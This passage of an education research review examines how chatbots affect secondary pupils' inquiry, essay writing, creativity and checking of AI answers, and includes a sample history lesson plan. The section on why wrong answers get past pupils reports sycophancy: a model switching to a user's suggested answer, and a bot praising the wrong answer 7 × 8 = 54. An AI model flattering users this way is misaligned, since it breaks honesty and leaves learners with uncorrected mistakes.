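The evidence favours having pupils write a claim and a first draft before they see any AI output. The chatbot can then comment on the draft, and the pupil can revise it with the chatbot closed. Pupils should write the next piece without AI, because a revised draft cannot show whether they have learned to find flaws in an argument without help.

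### Researching an open question

In an inquiry, the pupil has to weigh sources that disagree and decide what conclusion they support. With a search engine, the pupil must choose pages from a list, read them and compare them, whereas a chatbot returns one answer with most of the comparing already done.

Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, tested this difference in spring 2023 with 91 students at a German university. They randomly assigned the students to use either Google or ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The students had 20 minutes to find out whether a friend should worry about nanoparticles in sunscreen, a question that science had not settled. Afterwards, the students wrote a recommendation and justified it, but could not look back at what they had found.

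| Measure | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the task (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Difficulty of finding what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Effort spent on processing and connecting the content (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Quality of the reasons given (maximum 7) | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Stadler and colleagues found that the task felt easier to people using ChatGPT than to those searching with Google, but the ChatGPT users gave weaker reasons for their recommendations, by about 0.7 standard deviations. Both groups scored low on reasoning. The researchers also expected the ChatGPT users' recommendations to be more alike, but found no clear difference.

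The web links that current chatbots provide do not seem to prevent shallow learning. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people in total. In most of them, according to PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, people learned about a topic such as growing a vegetable garden, either from a chatbot or by following ordinary search results. Those who read AI summaries reported shallower knowledge, even when both groups saw the same core facts. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that when the summary came with links, only about one person in four clicked any.

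Smaller studies offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot with search among 20 people and found that the chatbot prompted richer exchanges but not broadly better learning. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), ChatGPT users scored somewhat lower than Google users on a test about the topic they had studied, but the difference could be due to chance. One participant noticed that ChatGPT suggested sources of protein as if everyone ate meat. Someone comparing several websites would be more likely to find plant-based sources such as lentils.

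There is little evidence from schools, and some of it favours AI. Masilamony (2024), in *Exploring the Applications of Generative AI in High School STEM Education*, studied 170 physics pupils at one Texas high school. After a short lecture, some reviewed the topic with classmates only, some with Google and some with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, with or without training in its use. Masilamony reports that AI modestly improved test performance and had a larger benefit for engagement. The study was not a full randomised trial and lasted only two lessons. The pupils were revising ideas a teacher had just explained, so they had no conflicting evidence to weigh.

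The gains that Contractor and Reyes found seem to contradict the search studies, but the tasks differed. In the sunscreen study, students had either a chatbot or a search engine. The American undergraduates had a set text and the web, and those who were also allowed AI spent a slightly larger share of their time reading and searching. AI may do more good when it is added to other sources than when it replaces them, which would explain both results, but no trial has compared the two arrangements directly.

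For a school inquiry, pupils could first write down the question and a provisional answer. They would then read two or three sources, chosen by the teacher if time is short, and note what each one claims and where the sources disagree. They would use the chatbot only after this, to ask which viewpoint is missing or what else to search for. They would read and check whatever it suggested, then write the conclusion without the chatbot.

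A chatbot can also teach in a set order itself. *Investigating Conversational Agents to Support Secondary School Students Learning Computer Science Principles* (Frazier, Damevski and Pollock, 2026) describes Aida, a chatbot the researchers built for American high school computing lessons. Aida uses replies they wrote in advance. It starts with an open question, then gives real-world examples and finally the formal definition. A teacher could instruct a chatbot on a school platform to follow a similar order, though a language model will not keep to it as reliably as a fixed script does.

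### Think first, then ask, then say what changed

Zahra, He and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, built a university course on research methods and statistics around a similar order. In spring 2025, 14 American undergraduates took the course, using ChatGPT as a "thinking partner". For each task, they were to think on their own, discuss their ideas with the chatbot, and then report how their thinking had changed. They handed in their chat logs with their work, and about five marks per assignment depended on how well they had used the chatbot.

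By the end, students felt more confident about every statistical topic on the questionnaire and rated their knowledge of AI more highly. Their scores on the Watson-Glaser critical-thinking test did not clearly change. Their average percentile fell from the 44th to the 37th for drawing conclusions, stayed at the 36th for evaluating arguments and rose from the 33rd to the 37th for recognising assumptions. With 14 students, changes of this size mean very little.

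The pilot had no control group, so it cannot show what the chatbot contributed. Students on a statistics course would probably become more confident about statistics with or without ChatGPT. The flat critical-thinking scores are just as hard to interpret, because a similar class without AI might have improved, stayed the same or got worse. The researchers would need to compare the results with those of a second class that had the same teacher and assignments but no chatbot.

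The chat logs are more useful to a teacher than the scores. Most often, students pasted a finished answer into the chatbot and asked whether it was right. Many then copied the reply below their own answer without changing anything. A few asked the chatbot to answer the reflection question for them. Only a small group argued with it or asked questions of their own, such as whether a shorter version of a well-tested questionnaire could be trusted if it gave similar scores.

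Part of the problem was that the chatbot often ended its replies with a question like "Does that make sense?" Students typed yes and moved on. Zahra and colleagues plan to change its instructions so that it asks open questions, and to give marks for visible disagreement with it. They also suggest writing separate instructions for each assignment and practising the method in class before using it for graded work. These changes are sensible, but the pilot did not test them.

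School pupils will probably need a more specific final step than "report what shifted". A teacher could ask them which sentence they changed, what was wrong with it, and which of the chatbot's suggestions they rejected. A pupil who has only asked whether the answer is right will struggle to reply to these questions.

### A history essay lesson, minute by minute

This 60-minute lesson is for pupils aged 14 or 15 who have already studied the Cuban missile crisis. The essay question is "How far was Khrushchev to blame for the crisis?" Pupils have two short sources. One is from President Kennedy's television address of 22 October 1962, in which he announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. The other is from Khrushchev's letter of 27 October, in which he offered to remove them if the Americans removed theirs from Turkey. No trial has tested the whole sequence, and the timings are a starting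 point.

| Minutes | AI | What pupils do | What they must produce alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Shut | Recall the main events of 1961 and 1962 | A short timeline from memory |
| 5–15 | Shut | Read both sources and underline anything unclear | One sentence on what each source claims |
| 15–20 | Open | Ask up to three questions about words or background | – |
| 20–33 | Shut | Make notes, choose a claim and type a paragraph | The notes and about 120 words of argument |
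| 33–40 | Open | Enter the paragraph and get one weakness and one objection | The objection, written down in their own words |
| 40–50 | Shut | Decide how to answer the objection and revise | The new paragraph, with a line on what changed and why |
| 50–60 | Shut | Read a third source that nobody has seen before | Three or four sentences on whether it supports their claim |

The chatbot is available for 12 minutes, with different instructions each time. From minute 15, it may explain words and events but may not summarise the sources or answer the essay question. From minute 33, it must identify the weakest sentence in the paragraph and raise one objection based on the two sources, without writing replacement text. If the school has no platform that lets the teacher set these rules, the teacher can run the chatbot on the classroom screen. The class can agree on three questions to ask it and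 later see its comments on one anonymous paragraph.

Suppose a pupil called Sara writes that Khrushchev was to blame for the Cuban missile crisis because he secretly put missiles in Cuba and lied about them. She quotes Kennedy's address but leaves out Khrushchev's letter. The chatbot points out that her paragraph does not deal with the American missiles in Turkey, which Khrushchev mentions in the letter. Sara has read it, so she knows about these missiles but has left them out of her argument. She writes the objection down in her own words, and the chatbot closes.

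She now has to decide how much the objection weakens her claim. She could drop the claim, or argue that the missiles in Turkey were no secret and so do not excuse Khrushchev's. She limits it instead, writing that Khrushchev was to blame for the secrecy but that each side had put missiles close to the other's borders. In a note to the teacher, she explains that she changed "was to blame" because the first version ignored half of her evidence.

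The third source describes a private meeting on the evening of 27 October, at which the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey as long as the deal stayed secret. In a weak answer, the pupil claims this proves the Americans were to blame. In a better one, the pupil argues that it shows they were willing to trade the missiles to end the crisis, which is different from having caused it. In the best answers, pupils might add that the Americans kept secrets as well as Khrushchev. The teacher collects these answers and marks them first, because the pupils wrote them without help.

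## Using AI in creative work

In creative lessons, a teacher has to watch how much the work varies across the class as well as what each pupil learns to make. Something has gone wrong if the whole class writes the same story, even a good one, whereas a whole class can sensibly reach the same judgement about Khrushchev in a history lesson.

Very little of the evidence on AI in creative work comes from secondary schools. Most experiments tested university students or adults recruited online, and creative skill is not among the main results of the strong school trials described earlier. Ringvold, Strand and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring AI assisted pattern making in art and crafts education*, note that few studies of AI images and creative work have included children and young people.

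### What the school studies show

*GenAI-driven storytelling on senior secondary students' Generative AI literacy and writing skills* (Kizilates, 2026) describes the closest thing to a school trial of story writing, carried out at a school in a poor district of Hong Kong. Its 76 pupils were randomly divided into two groups of 38. One group had ten hours of workshops over five weeks, in which pupils used AI to brainstorm, outline, illustrate and add music to a story. The other group had its usual English lessons. Pupils in both groups wrote a piece before and after, and each piece was scored out of 15 for word use, structure and creativity. The AI group's average rose from 3.34 to 8.71, while the other group's hardly changed.

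Scores more than doubled after ten hours, which is a suspiciously large gain for a change in skill. Kizilates does not state whether pupils wrote the final piece without AI, so the gain may come from AI assistance. The workshop pupils also spent ten hours working on stories, which could have helped them even without a chatbot.

In a smaller Hong Kong study, *Exploring AI-Generated text in student writing*, 23 secondary pupils wrote stories that mixed their own words with AI text, and experts scored the content, language and organisation. Stories with more of the pupil's own words scored higher, as did stories with more AI words. The scores are for AI-assisted work and do not cover originality.

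*Exploring the Application of Text-to-Image Generation Technology in Art Education* (2025) followed 30 pupils at a vocational high school in Taiwan through a course on making pictures from written prompts. Five teachers from the same school rated the pupils' work before, during and after the course. Their average score rose from 3.45 to 3.78 out of 5, according to the main text, though the abstract gives the starting score as 3.26. The study had no comparison group and no later test without AI. Scores rose most for technical proficiency and for integrating AI into the picture, so pupils may mainly have learned to operate the software.

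There is even less evidence on design and music. *Distinguishing Human from Machine* describes an eight-week programme in which 80 Australian secondary pupils designed Mars rovers with help from an AI system, but Marrone, Taddeo and Hill published that work in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The Hong Kong pupils generated music for their stories but were scored only on the writing.

No school study described here clearly shows that pupils had better ideas of their own once they no longer had AI, and surveys cannot fill that gap. *PRISM Profiles of AI Use Creativity and Authorship in High School Writing* (2026) reports how creative 246 pupils in California felt, which it distinguishes from how creative their work was.

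### How AI changes the ideas pupils have

#### A way past the blank page

A chatbot can help pupils who cannot start a piece of writing. It can suggest five openings in a few seconds, and changing someone else's idea is usually easier than producing one from nothing. Pupils in the Hong Kong workshops reported less anxiety about writing, and one of them told Kizilates that the AI "gives me a start". However, as noted earlier, pupils who use AI this way get less practice in divergent thinking.

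#### Fixation on early suggestions

Idea fixation means staying close to the first example one sees. A pupil who reads an AI-generated plot about a haunted lighthouse may spend the rest of the lesson developing that story instead of thinking of other plots.

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 60 people did a visual design task. Those who used an AI image generator stuck more closely to an example they had seen at the start than those who had no such help. They also produced fewer ideas, and their ideas were less varied and less original.

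Other experiments had more favourable results. In *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, AI reduced fixation for all designers while they were looking for ideas. Ge and Hou found that combining AI images with abstract pictures made designs more creative in a design-education setting. The experiments used different tasks, and participants probably wrote their prompts differently too. Someone who asks for variations on an example will get them, but asking for something unrelated may help them move away from it. Fixation is therefore not inevitable when pupils use AI, and teachers can reduce the risk.

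#### One source for the whole class

The third problem is that pupils who type similar requests tend to get similar ideas, because a language model mostly produces likely continuations. An individual pupil can't see this happening. Without AI, each pupil draws on different memories, books and games.

In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) asked for reasons the stars might be vanishing one by one. Three people suggested an artist erasing an illusion, a cloud crossing the galaxy, and aliens draining the stars' energy. Three answers from one AI model were a sheet of dark matter, a sheet of dark-matter-like organisms, and a living wave of dark matter.

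The same repetition appears in ordinary coursework. Dawn's *'Writing is thinking'* (2025) reports that Jocelyn Leitzinger, who teaches at the University of Illinois in Chicago, asked students to describe discrimination they had witnessed. In many of the accounts, the victim was a woman called Sally. Plots recur as well as names. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes GPT-4's endings for a Kafka story as conventional and lacking in variety, whereas Kafka's own ending was unusual.

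### Experiments on adults since 2024

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this subject. About 300 adults wrote eight-sentence stories. Some wrote without AI, while others could get either one short idea or up to five from an AI model. Independent raters judged the stories with AI ideas to be more creative, better written and more enjoyable. Stories by people who could get up to five ideas were rated about 8% more novel than those written without AI. The least creative writers gained most, and the most creative gained hardly anything. However, the stories with AI ideas were more similar to one another.

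Later work has largely confirmed the loss of variety. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, estimates the loss at 0.86 SD. The improvement in individual work is much smaller, at 0.27 SD, and depends on the model. People working with GPT-3.5 did better than people working alone, but people working with the more capable GPT-4 did not clearly do better. According to PsyPost's *Real world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer have since found the same loss of variety outside the laboratory.

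These studies measure work done with AI. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Harsh Kumar and colleagues, 2025) also tested how people perform without AI after using it. In two experiments with 1,100 people in total, one on divergent thinking and one on convergent thinking, some people got direct answers from a language model, some got coaching from one, and some worked alone. Everyone then did a final round without help. AI improved performance while people had it, but people who had used it could do worse in the final round than those who had worked alone throughout.

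In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 college students. For five days, one group did creative tasks with ChatGPT and the other did them without it. The ChatGPT group did better each day, but its advantage was gone on the seventh day, when it worked without ChatGPT, and had not returned after 30 days. The ChatGPT group's ideas still remained more alike than the other group's.

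In both experiments, the boost from AI disappeared once people stopped using it. The results differ on whether people ended up worse than before, and neither experiment tested teenagers. Schools should not assume that a month of writing stories with AI will damage pupils' imagination, but they have no good reason to expect it to improve either.

### The Bocconi and OpenAI experiment

In autumn 2025, researchers at Bocconi University in Milan and OpenAI ran an experiment on AI and original thinking with 1,053 first-year university students in 13 classes (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026, *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*). Each class received ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), a short training in causal reasoning, both, or neither.

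The training was a game of 12 questions with worked examples and feedback. Students practised setting out a chain of causes and effects, explaining why each link should hold, and naming conditions under which it would fail. Everyone then had 45 minutes to write a recommendation of up to 180 words on how the university's shop could attract more former students. Twenty master's students marked the answers on how well they would make people aware of the shop and get them to use it. Three of them marked each answer.

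| Outcome | Effect of ChatGPT | Effect of the training |
|---|---|---|
| Mark out of 5 (2.09 with neither) | +0.86 | No gain, perhaps slightly lower |
| Number of ideas in an answer | More than +0.5 SD | A smaller increase |
| Variety of ideas within an answer | A small increase | About +0.5 SD |
| Distance from other students' main ideas | No clear change | A clear increase |

ChatGPT improved the marks, and the training made the ideas more original. Trained students who also had ChatGPT still produced the wider range of ideas. However, the researchers had told trained students to use what they had learned, and nobody knows whether they would have done so a month later without the reminder.

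Students' more unusual answers got lower marks, as did answers that explained mechanisms or named possible failures. A school that marks stories or designs mainly for polish would give its pupils the same incentive to avoid original ideas. If a teacher wants unusual ideas, the mark scheme has to reward them.

The finding that ChatGPT did not reduce variety seems to contradict the meta-analysis, but the measure may have missed some of the loss. Asirvatham and colleagues compared each student's main idea with those of all the other participants, about half of whom did not have ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users' ideas could therefore have become more similar to one another without becoming more similar to everyone else's. Each group also had only three or four classes, so differences between classes could explain a modest effect, though hardly a gain of 0.86 marks.

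OpenAI sponsored the study, and four of the 12 authors have worked for the company: two are on its staff, one contributed while employed there and one was a paid contractor. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) says that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments", but the paper does not establish this. Its authors write that they did not trace how students reached their answers, and that they cannot tell whether students with ChatGPT learned anything or merely obtained better text. The study included no later test without AI.

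### Wider access or lost practice

Supporters of AI in creative subjects argue that it lets more people take part. A pupil with a good story but weak English can write it, and one who cannot draw can still make a poster. Reasonable evidence supports this argument, at least for finished work. The least creative writers gained most in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. In the laboratory study of designers, AI still helped people with little expertise when they turned ideas into finished work, while experts gained nothing at that stage and worked less efficiently.

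Opponents reply that young writers develop a voice by struggling to write, where voice means the choice of subjects, details and words that makes work recognisably one person's. Gupta and Shabista (2026), in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, compare the possible loss to the way relying on satellite navigation may weaken people's sense of direction. They propose ways to test their hypothesis but present no data.

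Some evidence suggests that using AI can make creative work less enjoyable. In *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?*, Mei, Brewis and colleagues gave 225 university students a creative writing task and found that AI improved the writing but made the experience worse. A pupil in the Hong Kong workshops worried, "is this really my idea?" Teenagers who enjoy writing less may write less, which could matter more in the long run than the quality of any single story.

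The two sides disagree partly because they have different pupils in mind. A chatbot that helps a pupil write a first story replaces very little practice if that pupil was not writing before, but the same help replaces a lot for a pupil who already writes often. As with the calculator in a physics lesson, the access argument is strongest when AI takes over something the lesson is not meant to teach, such as illustrating a story in an English lesson. Neither side can yet point to a study that followed teenagers' writing for a year.

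### Own ideas first, AI first, or AI as critic

Pupils may fixate on the first suggestion they see, so the timing of AI use may matter. Peinuan Qin and colleagues tested the effect of timing in 2025 with 60 people doing a writing task. People who used a language model from the beginning had fewer original ideas than those who first thought alone. They also felt less confident in their creativity and took less credit for the result.

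Two experiments from autumn 2026 divided creative work into steps and varied who did each one. Nguyen and colleagues collected 50 answers to each of eight tasks under each arrangement. Four tasks required a scientific hypothesis, for example about why the stars are vanishing, and four required a story of three to five sentences using three given words. Raters judged whether each answer was usable and how creative it was, and software measured how much the answers differed.

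In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had chains of contributors produce 427 stories. One contributor planned each story, another wrote it, and others then reviewed and revised it twice. In some chains people filled every role, in some AI did, and in the rest people filled one role and AI filled the others.

| Order of work | Quality | Variety between writers |
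|---|---|---|
| Person plans, AI writes and revises (Li and colleagues) | As creative as stories made entirely by AI | Higher than stories made entirely by AI |
| AI plans and drafts, person revises (Li and colleagues) | Less creative than stories made entirely by AI | Higher than stories made entirely by AI |
| AI suggests ideas, person writes (Nguyen and colleagues) | Not the main comparison | Above people alone for hypotheses, slightly below for stories |
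| Person drafts, AI finishes (Nguyen and colleagues) | Better than when AI drafts and a person finishes | Below people alone |
| AI does everything, person copies (Nguyen and colleagues) | The largest gain over people alone | The lowest |

Li and colleagues found that human involvement added the most variety at the start of the writing process, while Nguyen and colleagues found more variety when people wrote the final text than when they supplied ideas for AI to write up. These findings can both be true because Li and colleagues compared stories based on human plans with stories made entirely by AI. A human plan can make AI stories more varied but still leave them less varied than stories people write themselves. In Li and colleagues' experiment, AI also revised the human drafts twice, which may have removed much of what was unusual about them.

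Together, the experiments support having pupils plan before they open the chatbot and write the final version after they close it. No experiment has tested that exact sequence, in schools or elsewhere. But it has pupils practise the two steps in which people added the most variety.

It can sometimes make sense to start with AI. When people did the writing and could ask AI for new ideas at any time, their stories were nearly as varied as those of people working alone. Nguyen and colleagues also found that variety usually improved when the suggestions came from a mixture of five models given different characters to play. A teacher can imitate this by giving a stuck pupil several very different starting points, or by having the pupil include a real place or person from their own life in the request. A pupil who isn't stuck has little to gain from this.

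Using AI only as a critic is the least tested approach. A pupil writes a draft, the chatbot points out where a reader might lose interest, and the pupil decides what to change. The closest test in these experiments had AI finish a person's draft, so the AI changed the text itself. The essay studies described earlier make criticism a sensible choice, but feedback on a story is harder to judge than an objection to an argument, which is either sound or unsound. A story's oddest sentence may be its best, and a chatbot that calls it confusing might be steering the pupil back towards the average, so pupils should be free to reject the advice and explain why.

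### A class of 25, before and after

A teacher can check by hand whether pupils' stories become less varied when they use AI. In an invented example, 25 pupils write a short story without AI that begins "A letter arrives 30 years late". A week later, they write another that begins "A parcel arrives 30 years late", and this time they are allowed to use a general chatbot. The teacher sums up each story in one sentence and counts two stories as sharing a plot if they have the same main event and ending.

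| Plot | Stories without AI | Stories with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A dead grandparent reveals a family secret | 3 | 9 |
| Two people who lost touch meet again | 2 | 5 |
| A warning comes too late | 2 | 3 |
| Plots that only one pupil used | 18 | 8 |
| **Different plots in the class** | **21** | **11** |

The number of different plots has fallen by almost half. The change is larger when measured by how many pairs of stories share a plot. Twenty-five stories make 300 possible pairs (25 × 24 ÷ 2). Five of these pairs (1.7%) share a plot without AI, compared with 49 (16.3%) with AI. The nine stories about family secrets account for 36 of the 49.

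The formula that Nguyen and colleagues use for collective diversity can estimate what would happen if only some of the class used AI. If *x* is the share of pupils who do, then

share of pairs with the same plot = (1 − *x*)² × 1.7% + *x*² × 16.3% + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × 6.9%

The three parts cover pairs in which neither pupil used AI, both did, or only one did. The 6.9% comes from comparing every story in the first column with every story in the second, which gives 3 × 9 + 2 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 43 matches out of 625. If five of the 25 pupils used AI, about 4% of pairs would match, and if half the class did, about 8%. A teacher might easily overlook a few pupils using AI, but the stories become more repetitive as more pupils use it.

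The count is limited because nine stories about a family secret can still differ in setting, character and style, and a plot that nobody else used may be dull. Parcels may also suggest fewer plots than letters. In a fairer version, a random half of the class would use AI in the first week and the other half in the second, and somebody else would summarise the stories without knowing which were written with AI.

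If the class does lose variety, the teacher can change the order of work for the next story. Pupils might first spend ten minutes writing down three plots of their own, at least one set somewhere they know well. The teacher then asks a chatbot, on the classroom screen, for the ten most likely plots for the same opening, and the class rules them all out. Pupils whose three plots are all on the list change their best one until it no longer matches. The exercise uses the model's tendency to produce likely ideas to show pupils what to avoid, though nobody has tested whether it works.

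Pupils write the story with the chatbot closed. A few weeks later, the teacher should set another story with no AI at any stage and count the similar ideas again. The college students in Liu and Zhou's experiment still had similar ideas a month after they stopped using ChatGPT, and if the same had happened to the class, it would show in this later story.

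## Teaching pupils to check what AI tells them

Pupils can reject a chatbot's advice about a story as a matter of taste, but in most other schoolwork some of what it writes is wrong, and they have to notice. Uncritical acceptance means taking AI output as correct without checking it. This often causes no mistakes, because most answers to ordinary school questions are right.

### Why wrong answers get past pupils

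Pupils often do not know enough to spot an AI's errors. Education Week (2024) describes a chatbot's account of the Battle of Lexington, which began the American War of Independence. The chatbot wrote that an unknown British soldier fired first and that two or three British soldiers died. Nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldier died. A pupil new to the subject would have no reason to doubt either claim. In the early days of ChatGPT, *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023) found that university students judged its answers well only to the extent that they knew the subject themselves. This is a problem for schools because pupils tend to ask about things they have not yet learned.

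People can also mistake a fluent, confident tone for competence. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) reports that some university students described answers that were sophisticated and convincing but wrong. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which learners adopted fewer wrong answers when the chatbot expressed uncertainty. But when young people built their own chatbots for the 2026 study, 10- to 13-year-olds made them sound more confident than 14- to 18-year-olds did.

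Checking also takes effort, and it usually only confirms that the answer was right. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) describes the decision to check as an unconscious weighing of drawbacks and benefits. A pupil with three pieces of homework due the next day will not often check.

Finally, the chatbot may agree with the pupil's own mistake. Researchers call this tendency to side with the user sycophancy. In *Check My Work?* (2025), GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model of that year, switched to an answer suggested by the user on 6% of all questions. More capable models tended to do this less. *EduWild* (2026), a catalogue of failures in chatbots that teachers have set up, gives the example of a bot that replies "Exactly right, well done" to 7 × 8 = 54. Pupils find such errors especially hard to catch because they see no disagreement to look into.

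An AI tutor can also miss a mistake even when it isn't flattering the pupil. Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026), in *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, gave 23 German pupils aged 9 to 13 a voice tutor that could see their screens while they programmed. In conversations about errors, the tutor missed an existing one in 61.5% of its replies. It had missed only 15.7% in an earlier trial run, where a researcher described each error to it in a quiet room. All the pupils had watched a video explaining that the tutor could be wrong, yet nine of the 23 said afterwards that they trusted its answers to always be correct.

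Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In flight simulator experiments in the 1990s, pilots shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, although their other instruments showed nothing wrong. People with this bias may already know enough to spot the error, so teaching them more facts will not necessarily correct it.

### How many wrong answers pupils accept

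The most direct school experiment took place in Estonia in October 2024. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 final-year pupils eight mathematics puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions were wrong. Pupils could use ChatGPT's solution or choose their own answer.

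The pupils accepted 52% of the wrong solutions and rejected 28% of the right ones. In one puzzle about weighing objects, ChatGPT's working included an object that weighed minus 200 grams, but just over half of the pupils accepted the answer. Pupils don't need advanced mathematics to see that a negative weight is impossible, so automation bias or skimming is a better explanation than ignorance.

Pupils rejected a wrong solution 69 times but went on to find the right answer in only 22 of those cases. Pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong solutions but also rejected more right ones, so the extra time seems to have made them more suspicious but no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

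These percentages are rough because the study involved 36 pupils. The researchers also chose wrong solutions that looked trustworthy at first sight, and pupils had little incentive to score well because every participant entered the same prize draw. The experiment measures how pupils respond to errors but not how often they will encounter them, since current models would get most such puzzles right.

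Pupils also fail to spot vague answers. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) had 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 investigate six science problems with an early version of ChatGPT and rate every reply. The researchers report that pupils found 71% of the poor replies useful, compared with 76% of the good ones. This overstates the problem, because "useful" included the middle rating, which described a reply as giving general or incomplete information. That is a fair description of a vague answer.

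The pupils' behaviour is stronger evidence. Only 14 of the 63 asked any follow-up question. Even when pupils correctly rated a reply as unsatisfactory, they followed up less than a third of the time. Those who felt surest of the topic beforehand were worse at telling good replies from poor ones. This is consistent with the physics study, since pupils can feel sure of a topic without knowing it.

#### Adults and university students

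Adults do no better when AI gives them faulty advice. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the habit of adopting AI answers with little thought "cognitive surrender". In their experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. PsyPost reports that people answered about 46% of the questions correctly on their own, 71% with correct advice and 31% with faulty advice. Some people therefore gave up right answers for wrong ones. Participants' confidence rose even when the advice was wrong.

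Paying people for correct answers helps only a little. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that researchers chose because it was usually wrong on their questions. Access to the model cut accuracy from 27% to 9%, and the share of people who admitted they did not know fell from 44% to 3%. When people with access were paid for correct answers, accuracy rose to 16% and the share admitting they did not know rose to 8%. Low motivation is therefore unlikely to fully explain the Estonian results.

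*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 quiz conversations between students and ChatGPT and concluded that the students did not rely on AI too much. Students ignored correct suggestions and answered wrongly in 46 conversations, and followed incorrect advice to a wrong answer in only 13. But ChatGPT was usually right, so students had far more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. Students rejected incorrect advice and got the answer right in only nine conversations. The study shows that students can also lose marks by ignoring correct advice, but it does not show that they are good at catching errors.

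#### What pupils say about their own trust

Surveys give a much lower figure for blind trust in AI than experiments do. Sun Hongyan's article on how Chinese pupils use AI, *中小学生使用人工智能的影响因素与核心能力* (2026), reports a survey of 8,563 pupils in seven provinces and cities. Of these, 12.8% said they fully believed what AI told them, and 34.6% had come across wrong information from it. The sample includes both primary and secondary pupils, and the article does not give separate figures for secondary pupils.

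The 34.6% counts only errors that pupils noticed. Some of the other 65% may have used AI very little, and others may have believed every mistake they saw. The 12.8% also does not mean that the remaining pupils check what AI tells them, because a pupil can know that chatbots make mistakes and still copy one down. A teacher has to show pupils some errors to find out whether they can catch them.

### Scoring how well a pupil checks

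A fair test of pupils' checking includes correct answers as well as wrong ones, because a pupil who distrusts everything will catch every error. For example, a teacher could hand out 20 AI answers, 8 of them wrong, and ask pupils to flag the wrong ones. The teacher would then count both hits (wrong answers flagged) and false alarms (correct answers flagged).

| Pupil | Hits | False alarms | Hits minus false alarms | Correct judgements |
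|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks with some skill | 6 of 8 (75%) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 50 points | 15 of 20 |
| Flags everything | 8 of 8 (100%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 0 | 8 of 20 |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 8 (0%) | 0 of 12 (0%) | 0 | 12 of 20 |

Neither a pupil who flags every AI statement as wrong nor one who accepts every statement shows any ability to tell correct statements from incorrect ones. Both score zero when the false-alarm rate (the share of correct statements flagged) is subtracted from the hit rate (the share of incorrect statements flagged). If 12 of 20 statements are correct, a simple count of correct judgements would give the pupil who accepts everything 12 out of 20 without that pupil having checked any of them.

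Twenty answers are too few to grade an individual, since one extra hit adds 12.5 points, but they can show whether a class as a whole is too trusting or too suspicious. The teacher should also ask pupils to give a reason for each flag, because a pupil may be right to flag an answer but have the wrong reason.

### PISA on lessons in assessing AI information

In PISA 2025, about six in ten pupils across OECD countries said their lessons had included assessing the quality of AI-generated information. Pupils who had these lessons and used AI at least weekly to help them learn did slightly better in science than pupils who used it less or not at all, though the OECD chapter gives no figure for the difference.

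Better schools could easily explain a small difference like this. Pupils from better-off homes were more likely to report such lessons, and a school that teaches pupils about AI errors may also have more experienced science teachers and fewer staff shortages. After allowing for the social background of pupils and schools, the OECD found no average link between assessing AI content in lessons and science scores.

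The roughly eight in ten pupils who had lessons in assessing online information in general tended to score higher in science. The OECD suggests that judging AI output takes both general critical reading and some understanding of how AI produces information. If so, a lesson about chatbots will do little for pupils who cannot yet judge an ordinary web page. The higher science scores may also reflect better teaching, however, which a measure of social background does not capture. Schools therefore cannot use PISA to estimate what a lesson in checking would achieve, and only a trial can provide that estimate.

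### Trials of AI literacy lessons

AI literacy courses teach pupils how AI works, where it fails and how to use it. Many evaluations measure what pupils say about themselves. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students*, surveyed pupils aged 12 to 17 before and after one-day workshops at three schools. Afterwards, pupils rated their knowledge of AI and their confidence in using it more highly, and more of them recognised that Netflix and Spotify use AI. But the survey included no task in which pupils had to find errors. Similarly, *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2025) examined how well 111 pupils in six secondary classes in East Asia wrote requests to a chatbot and how confident they felt.

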